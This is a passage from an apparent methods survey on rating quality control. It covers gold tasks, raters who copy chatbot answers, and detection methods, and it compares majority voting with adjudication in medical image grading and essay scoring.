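Once raters have seen the feedback on visible gold tasks, they know which items were tests and can tell others. Hidden gold tasks are safer, but Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that raters who pool information can identify them even when they look exactly like ordinary items. They built a working system to do this and tested it on data from a commercial platform. The system still worked when gold tasks were randomised or automatically generated in various ways. The test does not show how many raters attempt this.

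Gold tasks are repeated more often than ordinary items, so a group of raters who compare notes can identify the gold tasks, though no single rater can. Suppose 100 raters each score 100 items, ten of them gold tasks from a pool of 50, and each ordinary item goes to three raters. Each gold task then appears 20 times on average, and each ordinary item three times. Choosing gold tasks from the ordinary items, as Liu, Cai and colleagues did, makes them look like the rest but doesn't hide the repetition.

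A larger pool makes gold tasks harder to recognize by how often they appear. With 333 gold tasks in this example, each would appear about three times, as often as the other tasks. But at the roughly €90 per gold task that Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent on their survey of research papers, the pool would cost about €30,000. Rotation, in which the evaluator retires each gold task after a set number of uses, is a compromise. With a limit of six uses, the example needs 167 gold tasks, and raters who share information about them have less time to benefit from it.

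The evaluator can also choose the gold tasks afterwards, by having experts settle the scores of a random sample of items that raters have already finished. Raters cannot recognise these tests, because they were ordinary items when the raters scored them. Each settled item checks only the three raters who scored it, so ten checks per rater again require about 333 items. The results also come too late to keep a careless rater out. For a long project, it seems sensible to use a modest rotating pool for early warning and a random sample afterwards to check the early results. A rater who does much better on the pool than on the sample has probably recognised the pool or found its items easier.

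### Raters who answer with a language model

A rater who pastes each item into a chatbot doesn't need to know which ones are gold tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. About 31 of the 44 had taken precautions, and about 19 had used attention checks. The checks evidently didn't keep out all the AI answers, but we can't tell from these figures how many they prevented. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

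That 44% is the share of researchers who had ever noticed a case. The share of answers that came from AI may be much smaller. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on AI chat histories donated by Prolific participants. AI assistance was less than a quarter as common as some estimates of the resulting bias had assumed, though researchers routinely approved the submissions that involved it. The true rate could be higher, because 76.5% of the donors also used other AI services more than once a month, and the study did not include histories from those services. People who cheat may also be less willing to donate their histories.

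Researchers who collect written answers mostly look for an AI-like style or unusually fast work to detect raters who use a language model. A score from 1 to 5 has no style, so researchers who collect scores must rely on speed and gold tasks. Ordinary attention checks do little to catch a model. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Westwood in which an automated survey respondent passed about 99.8% of them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two language models passed a check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% of the paid raters did, despite a bonus for passing. Excluding everyone who failed such a check would favour raters who used a chatbot over those who read the text themselves.

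Some newer checks use tasks that AI agents do badly. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an unpublished benchmark in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a check based on a video, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. Such a check wouldn't detect a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for the ratings, and better agents will presumably learn to pass it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a project that treated carelessness and AI use as separate problems. To detect carelessness, the researchers had three of every 30 posts tell the rater which label to select, and they discarded a rater's labels for the batch if two of these checks failed. To limit AI use, they prohibited it, blocked known agent browsers and flagged raters who selected and copied the text of a post.

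Gold tasks can still catch raters who copy from a chatbot if the chatbot gets the tasks wrong. Choosing gold tasks by a reward model's certainty is therefore risky, because the items it is most certain about are likely to be easy for a chatbot too, and these raters will pass nearly all of them. An evaluator could instead run candidate tasks through several current chatbots and keep those that the chatbots misjudge but that can be settled by looking up a fact, such as a wrong dose. These tasks become harder to find as models improve, so the evaluator has to repeat the search with each new generation.

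If the models misjudge very few items, ratings copied from them may be accurate. They are still a problem when the ratings are meant to test an LLM judge, because they aren't independent of it. Suppose honest raters agree with the judge on 80% of items, and 30% of the labels are copied from the judge's own model. Measured agreement then rises to 86%, even though the judge is no better.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that measures what a rater adds to a model's answers and requires no gold tasks. The evaluator first has a language model label the items, and groups together the items to which it gave the same label. Within each group, the method compares how often a rater agrees with a colleague on the same item and how often the rater's label for one item matches the colleague's label for a different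 one. With two possible labels, the rater's score is

$$P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match across different items})$$

averaged over the groups according to their size.

Suppose the model labels 100 answers safe, but ten of them contain a wrong dose. Two careful raters both flag those ten, so their labels always match on the same item. Their labels on different items match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so each rater scores 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. A rater who copies the model calls every answer safe, which matches a careful rater's labels 90% of the time on both the same item and different items, and so scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

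Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of subjective labels, with simulated cheats and five types of language model. It worked well against raters who copied a model or guessed on some or all items. The supporting evidence covers cases where the evaluator and the cheat use the same model. If they use different models, the cheats' answers may still agree with each other in ways that the evaluator's labels don't explain. The method also can't reliably detect raters who form their own opinion first and then blend it with the model's.

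The score is also unreliable when most raters overlook the same thing. If only one rater looks up the doses and flags the ten wrong ones, while all the others call everything safe, that rater matches a colleague 90% of the time in both comparisons and scores 0, like someone who copied the model. A few gold tasks with wrong doses would distinguish the careful rater from the copier.

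## Comparisons in medical image reading

Medical researchers can test voting and adjudication on the same images. Several specialists read an image separately, the researchers count their votes, and the specialists then meet to discuss it. The most detailed comparison of this kind concerns diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina and can cause vision loss. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the stage at which fragile new vessels grow).

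### Three specialists and 1,958 photographs

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists independently grade 1,958 photographs from a screening network. The specialists then met and discussed every image they had disagreed on until they settled on one grade. The researchers excluded 145 poor-quality photographs and compared the grades on the other 1,813.

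By the final grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists had individually found between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote had found 88.1%. The other 25 were identified only in the discussion, and the majority had seen no disease in 22 of them. The majority wrongly graded only 10 of the remaining 1,603 photographs as moderate or worse.

Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs and raised it on 97 of them. This fits a panel in which one specialist often notices something faint that the other two missed. The most common change, from no disease to mild, affected 58 photographs, nearly half of all the mild cases.

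### What the votes got wrong

Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists (eye doctors without the retina specialists' extra training) grade the photographs. A retina specialist then examined the 193 cases in which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade, and recorded a likely cause for each.

The most common cause of disagreement, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that may be the only sign of mild disease. Another 20% came from artefacts, such as dust on the camera lens, which can look like a microaneurysm. In most of these cases, the ophthalmologists had graded the eye too severely. In another 16%, the two groups differed over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded as mild or moderate.

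A colleague can often settle the first two kinds of error by pointing at the spot, or by noticing that the same speck appears on other photographs. These errors resemble the wrong dose in the chatbot's answer. Another 13% of the cases concerned the extent of the damage, which is more a matter of degree.

The specialists' discussion also revealed that some of them had misread a rule for identifying macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Under the protocol, they were to refer a patient if fatty deposits lay within a certain distance of the centre, but some had been using twice that distance. Once they discovered this, they reassessed every photograph that might show the condition. If two of the three had misread the rule, a majority vote would have produced labels based on the wrong distance, and the one specialist who followed the protocol would have looked like the poor rater.

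### A panel that judges itself

The comparison favours adjudication because Krause and colleagues defined the correct grade as the one the panel reached through discussion. The discussion therefore had to score 100%, and the vote could at best match it. If two specialists had been right and the third had persuaded them to accept a wrong grade, the study would have counted the vote as wrong.

As in discrepant analysis, the panel re-examined only the disagreements, so shared mistakes stayed in the reference grades. If all three specialists had overlooked moderate disease on 20 other photographs, the majority vote would have found 80% of the cases instead of 88%, and the discussion 91% instead of 100%.

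Nor do the 25 missed photographs show that voting worked badly. The table compares both majorities with what the formula for independent votes predicts:

| Graders | Found individually | Found by majority | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 88.1% | 87% |
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 83.8% | 85% |

Voting did about as well as the theory allows. The ophthalmologists are the fairer test because they had no part in setting the reference grades.

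Some of the vote's apparent errors may not have been mistakes. The specialists found that the published scale left gray areas between grades, and they agreed on sharper boundaries during their discussions. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. A grader who applied the published scale reasonably could therefore disagree with the panel without having missed anything.

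*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (2018) describes a similar problem in studies where a subspecialist re-read a colleague's images. The subspecialists changed many of the reports, but their own readings were also the standard for deciding who was right.

Evaluators of AI systems use such panels too. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* compared ChatGPT-5's readings of dental X-rays with the verdicts of three experts. The experts read each X-ray separately, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and voted if they still disagreed. Their separate readings would have shown how often they agreed, but the researchers considered reliability tests inapplicable because the standard was a consensus.

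Other evaluators deliberately avoid discussion. For *Ran Score* (2026), a measure of the quality of AI-written X-ray reports, six radiologists labelled reports independently, and at least four had to agree on a label. The researchers left out adjudication to preserve the natural variation among readers. However, a single label chosen by vote hides that variation as much as one reached by discussion. Publishing all six labels would preserve it.

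### How the reference standard changes a measured gain

Krause and colleagues were also improving an algorithm that grades the photographs. They measured it by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph without it. The table shows the results by both reference standards:

| Reference standard | Original algorithm | Higher image resolution | All improvements |
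|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The total gain is 0.034 by the majority's grades and 0.044 by the adjudicated ones. (The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives a starting value of 0.934, which would make the adjudicated gain larger.) Higher resolution provided about three quarters of the gain by the majority's grades but only about two fifths by the adjudicated grades, so a team deciding what to work on next could reach different conclusions from the same experiment depending on which grades it used.

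Measured against the adjudicated grades, higher image resolution raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984. Measured against the majority's grades, it helped only slightly. Higher resolution should help an algorithm find microaneurysms, which may fill a single pixel or less in the smaller images and about seven pixels in the larger ones. But the algorithm loses credit for finding a microaneurysm that the majority overlooked.

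The adjudicated grades may slightly overstate the final algorithm's performance, because the team chose the algorithm's settings using 3,737 other photographs with adjudicated grades. Part of the extra gain could come from matching the way such panels grade. Still, the approach required little adjudication, since those photographs made up only about 0.2% of the development data.

In a more recent experiment, the reference standard affected whether an AI assistant seemed to help. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with the assistant and once without. By the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without the assistant and 65.3% with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then placed 23 of the 50 X-rays in a borderline grade. On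 the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the assistant and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The smaller gain comes mostly from leaving out the borderline X-rays, because students showed no significant gain on the remaining 27 under the original labels either. Judged by those labels, students who saw the assistant's answers on the borderline X-rays corrected 116 mistakes and abandoned 26 right answers. But the assistant had learned from labels in the same dataset, so its answers may have led students to match the way that dataset was labeled on X-rays where nobody could say which answer was right.

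The new panel wasn't a very reliable standard either. Its members had a kappa of only 0.18 before discussion, and after discussion they sometimes gave different grades to X-rays with identical votes. That can be legitimate, since the votes don't record everything the readers saw, but it makes the result hard for others to reproduce. Baltay and colleagues conclude that the findings depended on which of the two expert standards was used, and don't claim that their own panel was closer to the truth.

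The method of settling disagreements sometimes makes little difference. In *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020), pathologists marked dividing cells in tumours from dogs. The researchers settled disputes by a third pathologist's vote in one version of the dataset and by consensus among the pathologists in another. The versions' totals differed by 30 cells, or 0.22%, and algorithms trained and tested on them scored 0.791 and 0.790. The small difference in totals could hide labels that changed in opposite directions, but the algorithms' scores give no sign that this mattered.

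### Comparing separate panels

One way to avoid judging a panel by its own consensus is to have other readers repeat the whole procedure. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, did this at a reading centre in Wisconsin with photographs of 129 eyes and a 12-step scale. They repeated each of three procedures: a single reader, two readers with a senior colleague to settle disputes, and a majority vote of three or more readers.

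All three procedures gave repeatable grades, with weighted kappas above 0.8, and the majority vote had the highest. But it left 11% of the eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two, possibly because three readers can easily choose three different steps on a 12-step scale, which leaves no majority. If the calculation left those eyes out, the majority vote's kappa was also based on eyes that were easier to agree on. Domalpally and colleagues preferred adjudication because it combined high agreement with little lost data. The median would also work when all the readers have given a grade, because it exists even if they all differ.

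Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, gave 499 retinal photographs to five panels of three specialists. One panel met in person. The other four worked online on their own schedules, with members taking turns reviewing each disputed photograph until they agreed. Agreement between the online panels' final grades and the in-person panel's ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 on a version of kappa that penalizes a two-grade difference four times as much as a one-grade difference.

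Two of the online panels also used a rubric based on specific features of the photograph. They needed fewer rounds to agree, and their grades matched the in-person panel's about as well as the grades from panels without the rubric did (0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.94 and 0.95). Listing features probably helps because a specialist can see whether a colleague has found a different lesion or drawn a different conclusion from the same one. The high agreement makes it unlikely that the final grades reflected one panel's quirks, but it doesn't rule out mistakes common to the whole profession or show that simple votes would have agreed less.

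Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, did compare votes with discussion across panels. Two separate groups of radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, with three readers from each group on every image. The readers in each panel then exchanged anonymous written comments on their disagreements for up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled whatever remained. The table shows how well the two panels agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

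| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one flag counts | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting improved on single readers for every finding. Discussion added a clear further improvement only for fractures and fluid. (The paper's abstract also lists collapsed lung as improved, but the figures don't bear this out.)

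Fractures are easy to overlook but easy to recognise once someone points them out. In the panel whose disputes Duggan and colleagues traced in detail, every disputed fracture was eventually marked present. Marking a fracture present whenever any reader flagged it produced the same agreement, so an evaluator could have skipped the discussion. However, the panels would also agree more if their members deferred to whoever reported a fracture, and the researchers had no CT scans to check whether the fractures were real.

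For fluid in the lungs, the readers mostly disagreed about how much was enough to report. Discussion helped, but agreement remained low. Duggan and colleagues recommend defining the threshold clearly. Evidence could settle some disagreements about degree. On one X-ray, two readers called the heart normal until the third measured its width relative to the chest and convinced them otherwise.

For nodules, discussion made the two panels agree less with each other. One panel more often settled on "unsure", which the researchers counted as present, and it also reported more cases of every finding except fractures. Discussion within a panel can't remove differences in strictness between panels. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, each panel resolved its internal disagreement, but the two reached opposite conclusions.

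According to the 2018 review of double reading, Hessel and colleagues (1978) combined chest X-ray readings by eight radiologists in several ways. The most effective method overall was to have a third radiologist read the image blind whenever two disagreed, and to use that reading as the deciding vote. This cut errors by 37%. For a yes-or-no finding, this method gives the same result as a majority of three but requires the third reading only for disputed images.

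### Checks against surgery, follow-up and CT scans

Separate panels can still make the same mistake. To find it, researchers need evidence from outside the images, such as surgical findings or a later diagnosis of cancer.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested voting in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, using 101 radiologists' readings of 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. On average, a radiologist flagged 76.2% of the cancers and 33.6% of the healthy women. Groups that voted did better than their own best member. Depending on the voting threshold, five radiologists could find 86.1% of cancers with about the same false alarm rate as one radiologist, or reduce false alarms to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers.

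If five radiologists with these average rates had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have achieved both improvements at once, finding 91% of the cancers and raising false alarms on only 21% of healthy women. The shortfall from these figures suggests that the radiologists tended to make mistakes on the same mammograms. Wolf and colleagues had no data on discussions, so they could not compare voting with adjudication.

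*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* estimated the effect of adding a second reader and discussing disagreements, and included cancers that came to light between screenings. The share of cancers found would have risen from 63.9% to 68.6%, with 37 more cancers found and 148 more referrals. In one case, the readers discussed and dismissed a cancer that the first reader had flagged. Nearly a third of the cancers would still have gone undetected, although some may not have been visible at screening.

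Adjudication can also remove false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double reading arbitration improves cancer detection mammograms* reports on 805,206 women. The first reader recalled 4.76% of them for more tests, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%. Arbitrating the disagreements reduced recalls to 4.08%, about 17,000 fewer women than if everyone flagged had been recalled. The second readers alone had found 627 of the 7,055 detected cancers. Arbitration may also have cleared some women who had cancer, and only follow-up can show how many.

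The gains were smaller for lung cancer. Quekel (2001), in *Detection of lung cancer on the chest radiograph*, tested 14 readers on 100 X-rays, 30 of them from patients with early lung cancer. Individual readers found between 20% and 60% of the cancers. Combining two independent readings improved the odds ratio (the odds of flagging a cancer divided by the odds of flagging an X-ray without one) by 4%, and having pairs re-read their disagreements together improved it by 14%. For a reader who finds 40% of cancers, a 14% improvement with no change in false alarms means finding about 43%. Two readers this weak will both miss many of the same cancers, which limits what re-reading their disagreements can achieve. Wang, Klaveren and colleagues, in *No benefit for consensus double reading at baseline screening*, found that consensus double reading had no advantage over single reading among 7,557 people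 who had CT scans for lung cancer.

Shah, Astuto and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists*, compared a vote with a group decision. Three radiologists looked for damage to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, on MRI scans of 36 patients. The standard was what surgeons had found when they examined the same knees from the inside with a camera. At least 15 days after reading the scans alone, the radiologists read them again as a group. Each used a virtual magnet to pull a marker on a shared screen towards an answer, and could see where the group was heading. They didn't talk, and they didn't know who was pulling in which direction.

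| Method | Damaged knees identified (of 21) | Healthy knees identified (of 15) | Total correct (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Most confident radiologist | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Group decision | 19 | 8 | 27 |

The vote did badly on healthy knees, probably because each radiologist tended to see damage that the surgeons didn't find. The group decision corrected some of these false alarms but missed two damaged knees.

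However, the evidence for the group method is weak. It rests on a net difference of four knees, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is too few for statistical significance. The radiologists were also reading the scans for a second time, and the separate vote was not repeated to show how much that helped. Because the radiologists did not exchange reasons, the experiment tests group influence more than adjudication based on evidence. The surgeons may have missed some damage because the camera gives a narrow view.

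Even a good outside standard may not give the score a rater should have chosen. A CT scan can reveal a nodule that no one could see on an X-ray, and a reader who misses it hasn't read the X-ray badly. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists first use the CT scan to establish what is wrong with the patient, then decide whether each abnormality is reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. But radiologists who already know where a nodule is may overestimate how visible it was. It would help to check that judgment with a few other radiologists who haven't seen the CT scan, showing them the X-ray mixed in with X-rays of healthy patients.

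## Comparisons in essay scoring

No independent test, like surgery or a CT scan in medicine, can show which rater scored an essay correctly. Researchers therefore compare averaging with adjudication by checking whether a second team of raters or experts would give the same score, or how well the score predicts the student's other work. Testing programmes have published such comparisons for more than 25 years, and in most of them adjudicating essay scores seems to bring little benefit.

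### Five ways to settle two scores

When two raters disagree on an essay, the simplest solution is to average their scores. Ahmadi (2019), in *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, describes four alternatives. Three bring in a third rater. Under expert judgment, the third score replaces the first two. Under tertium quid (Latin for "third thing"), the programme averages the third score with the nearer of the first two and drops the other. Under parity, it averages all three. In the fourth alternative, the original raters discuss their disagreement.

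Suppose two raters give an essay 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and a third gives it 6. The table shows the final score under each rule and the typical (root-mean-square) error for essays with a disagreement this wide. These error figures are calculated for three equally good raters whose own errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Method | Final score | Typical error |
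|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first two | 5.5 | 1.1 points |
| Third score alone | 6 | 1.5 points |
| Tertium quid | 6.5 | 1.3 points |
| Parity | 5.67 | 0.9 points |

With a third rater of ordinary ability, tertium quid is worse than leaving the first two scores alone. If the third score is too high, it will usually be nearer to the higher of the first two, so the rule tends to keep two scores that err in the same direction. Parity does best because it keeps all three scores.

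Tertium quid works better than parity when one of the first two raters has overlooked a fact. If two raters give the chatbot answer with the wrong dose a 5 and a 1, and a third looks up the dose and gives it a 1, tertium quid produces the correct score of 1, while parity produces 2.33. Parity is better suited to ordinary differences in judgment, which probably account for most disagreements about essays.

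### Third readings in Pennsylvania

In *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, Hill (2001) tested what third readings achieve. More than 1,500 students across Pennsylvania each wrote four essays, and two separate teams of three raters scored every essay from 1 to 4 on each of five aspects of writing. Because the third raters had already scored every essay, Hill could apply any adjudication rule afterwards and check whether the two teams would have reached the same result. An essay's total was the sum of two raters' scores, up to a maximum of 40, and Hill set the pass mark at 25.

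The first comparison was between no adjudication and a third reading after any disagreement on any aspect:

| | No adjudication | Third reading after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Essays read a third time | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between the teams' totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Totals within 2 points of each other | 56% | 68% |
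| Essays passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Only the share of totals within 2 points improved much, and Hill attributed most of that improvement to an arithmetic effect of the adjudication rule, which made nearly every total even. When Hill rounded the odd totals in the other group up to the next even number, 64% of them were within 2 points as well. Together, the two teams would have needed about 226 third readings to avoid one contradictory pass decision. Hill concluded that these results did not justify recommending adjudication as a general practice.

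The even totals may also explain why the third readings helped so little. A total is always even when it is the sum of two identical scores for each aspect, so the rule usually discarded at least one of the three ratings. Keeping all three should have worked better. If the raters' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.85 between one pair of raters and another implies a correlation of about 0.89 between one group of three and another.

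Hill then tried reviewing only the essays near the pass mark, using the two highest of the three scores. On single essays, this meant rereading 19%, and the teams contradicted each other on 12%. When a third rater instead decided every case where one rater passed the essay and the other failed it, the figures were 18% and 13%.

Using more essays per student made a larger difference. Pennsylvania planned to base its decision on three essays, so Hill added up three for each student, with a pass mark of 75:

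| Essays given a third reading | Share reread | Students failed by both teams | Contradictory decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21% | 9% |
| One rater passed the essay and the other failed it | 18% | 19% | 9% |
| Essay's total was 1 to 4 points below the pass mark | 15% | 20% | 8% |
| Either rater's score was just below the pass mark | 28% | 19% | 9% |
| Student's total was 1 to 4 points below the pass mark | 7% | 18% | 8% |

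The difference between 8% and 9% is mostly rounding, since the teams disagreed on 146 of 1,719 students under the most consistent rule and 150 under the least consistent. Hill considered the last rule the most cost-effective because it required the fewest third readings. In 2001 the rule would have been impractical with paper essays, because someone would have had to find all three by the same student, but Hill noted that it would be easy with scanned essays.

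Both teams scored the same essays, so contradictions fell from 14% to about 9% only because raters' errors cancel out more over six readings than over two. Extra essays also reduce the effect of drawing a lucky or unlucky topic, which these figures don't measure. Each of the four additional readings per student cut contradictions by about 1.25 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for each third reading under the first rule. The advantage of more essays is therefore smaller per reading than the totals suggest.

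The rules for scores near the pass mark are also biased toward passing students. They allow a review only for students who are failing and keep the two highest scores, so a review can raise a result but never lower it. Part of the apparent gain in consistency may come from passing more students, since a rule that passed everyone would produce no contradictions.

Hill's results apply to routine third scores. The third rater was an ordinary member of the team who scored every essay, and nobody discussed a disputed essay or pointed to evidence in it. An adjudicator who knew more than the first two raters, or who could see their reasons, might have done better.

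### When resolving scores inflates reliability

Hill judged each team against the other. Many programmes instead report how well the raters of the same essay agree, and the method of resolving disagreements can distort that figure. *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson and colleagues, 2000) examined four common methods from a national survey of testing agencies. Some methods gave higher reliability than others, but the researchers warned that some of these figures may be inflated. They also showed that the choice of method can change the share of essays that pass.

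Tertium quid can inflate the correlation between raters. If three raters assign scores at random from a bell curve without reading the essays, the correlation between any two of them is 0. But if the programme gives every essay a third score, keeps it with the nearer of the first two, and correlates the scores it kept, the result is about 0.46. The raters appear to agree moderately well because the rule removes whichever of the first two scores is farther from the third.

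An evaluator can avoid this by calculating agreement from the original scores. To find out whether the resolved scores are more reliable, the evaluator needs a second team that scores the same items separately, as in Pennsylvania.

Later comparisons found only small differences between tertium quid and parity. According to Ahmadi, Johnson and colleagues obtained the highest reliability with parity in their 2000 and 2001 studies. In 2003, they found similar results for both methods, with slightly higher agreement between raters for parity and somewhat lower validity for tertium quid. By contrast, Elosua Oliden (2022) found in *Validity evidences for scoring procedures of a writing assessment task* that tertium quid gave more reliable scores than parity or the mean of the raters on a writing test used in a professional setting. However, the tertium quid scores fitted less well with the idea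 that the test measures a single skill. This would be expected if tertium quid improves agreement by dropping scores that disagree, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

### What third-rater rules miss

A rule that sends disagreements to a third rater also misses essays that both raters got wrong in the same way. Myford and Wolfe (*When raters disagree, then what*, 2002) checked how many suspect ratings such a rule caught in the April 1997 session of the Test of Spoken English. The rule often missed unusual patterns of ratings that a statistical analysis flagged. Myford and Wolfe recommend using both the rule and the analysis, and having an expert review the flagged cases before the programme reports a score.

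The analysis measures how well a set of ratings fits a model of the test. The model estimates how able each student is, how severe each rater is, and how difficult each aspect of the task is. If most students do better on spelling than on organization, a student who scores low on spelling and high on organization has a surprising profile. The student may have that mix of abilities, or a rater may have made a mistake. In either case, the overall score is worth checking, even if both raters gave the same total.

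*Exploring the correspondence between traditional score resolution methods and person fit indices* (Wind and Walker, 2019) compared this check with the usual rule on science and social studies essays. The two methods flagged many of the same students, but not all. Replacing the disputed ratings with resolved ones made most of the flagged students' profiles more plausible. How much they improve depends on the resolution method. *Exploring the Impacts of Different Score Resolution Procedures on Person Fit* (Wind and Walker, 2020) compared no resolution, tertium quid, parity and a testing programme's own rule on the same data, and found that the fit of students' scores differed substantially among them.

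They went further with a simulation in *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments*. It had 5,000 students and 50 raters, and two randomly chosen raters scored each student's writing on four aspects. For some students, one of the two raters applied a distorted pattern of severity across the aspects. Wind and Walker compared two ways of choosing which essays to rescore:

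| Students still flagged after rescoring | Rescore when raters differ by 2 points or more | Rescore when the profile is surprising |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's scores were distorted | 70% to 82% | 1% to 2% |
| Student's abilities really were uneven | 75% to 93% | 79% to 94% |

An accurate rescoring of a student with uneven abilities should still look uneven, so the second row doesn't show a failure. The gap in the first row probably exaggerates the advantage of checking profiles, since that method was judged by the same statistic it used to select essays. The simulation also drew the replacement scores from the model's own assumptions about a normal rater. A plausible profile can still be wrong. If both raters overlook a copied paragraph, the scores may fit the model perfectly.

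### Raters who negotiate

The most direct test of discussion in essay scoring is a 2005 study by Johnson and colleagues. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) describes how they compared discussed scores and averaged scores with those of an expert committee. The two methods were almost equally accurate for overall scores, style, sentence formation and conventions such as spelling. Discussion was slightly more accurate for content and organization, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaged scores never correlated more closely with the experts' scores than discussed scores did.

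Ahmadi also summarizes two other studies of discussion. Clauser, Clyman and Swanson found in 1999 that it made scores only minimally more precise, and Smolik concluded in 2008 that it was unsatisfactory for resolving scores but could be useful for training. If discussion and averaging are equally accurate, the extra time that discussion takes from both raters is a reason to average instead.

Discussion may favor the more assertive rater. To test for this, Johnson and colleagues checked whether the agreed score matched one rater's original score more often than the other's. It did, but the difference was not significant, and in those cases the agreed scores still correlated at 0.86 with the experts' scores. A match with one rater doesn't by itself show pressure, because that rater may have had the better argument.

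Pressure is still possible without a match. Ahmadi (2020) analyzed three discussions among five raters of spoken English and found that some raters dominated, though not necessarily by talking more, taking more turns or getting others to change their scores. A rater could also dominate by influencing how the group understood the criteria. If one rater persuades the others that grammar matters most, that opinion affects every later score, including those the group never discusses.

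Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of experienced raters in Denmark, where joint scoring is common throughout the education system. The two raters in each pair scored 15 exam essays separately and then met to agree on final scores. Some raters talked more than their partners, but Lindhardsen judged their participation broadly equal. The raters believed that they had reached the most accurate scores possible, but nobody checked those scores against an independent standard.

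Lindhardsen also argues that agreement with experts is the wrong test, because the quality of writing is partly subjective. On this view, one score that two people had to defend is worth more than two matching scores that nobody questioned. The argument is appealing where several scores are defensible. But raters in this kind of system who arrive with similar scores usually discuss the essay little or not at all, so the scores that look most secure get the least scrutiny.

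In *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*, Trace, Janssen and Meier (2017) analyzed 524 scores from an English placement test. Negotiation greatly reduced the raters' biases towards particular students and parts of the rubric, but left their general severity unchanged. Some of the reduction may be automatic, because two raters who settle on the same score can no longer differ. The unchanged severity matters more for accuracy, since two lenient raters who negotiate will still be lenient. In *Rater Negotiation Scheme*, Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı (2020) recorded 99 discussions among 30 teachers and classified the moves in their arguments. Such a scheme could help researchers tell whether raters settled a disagreement using evidence from the essay or one rater simply gave way.

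Discussion may be more valuable as training. The five raters in Ahmadi's 2019 study scored 15 recordings of spoken English, attended three sessions discussing other recordings, and then scored the original 15 again. In the sessions they discussed every recording, not only the disputed ones, and discovered that they had sometimes given the same score for different reasons. Afterwards they scored more quickly and confidently, and a statistical analysis showed improvements in severity and consistency. However, the study had no comparison group, and the raters had already heard the recordings once. Their greater confidence also doesn't show that they became more accurate. Before the discussions, one rater wavered between 3 and 4 for a speaker and settled on 4. Afterwards, the same rater gave that speaker a 4 without hesitation.

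### One experienced examiner or several ordinary ones

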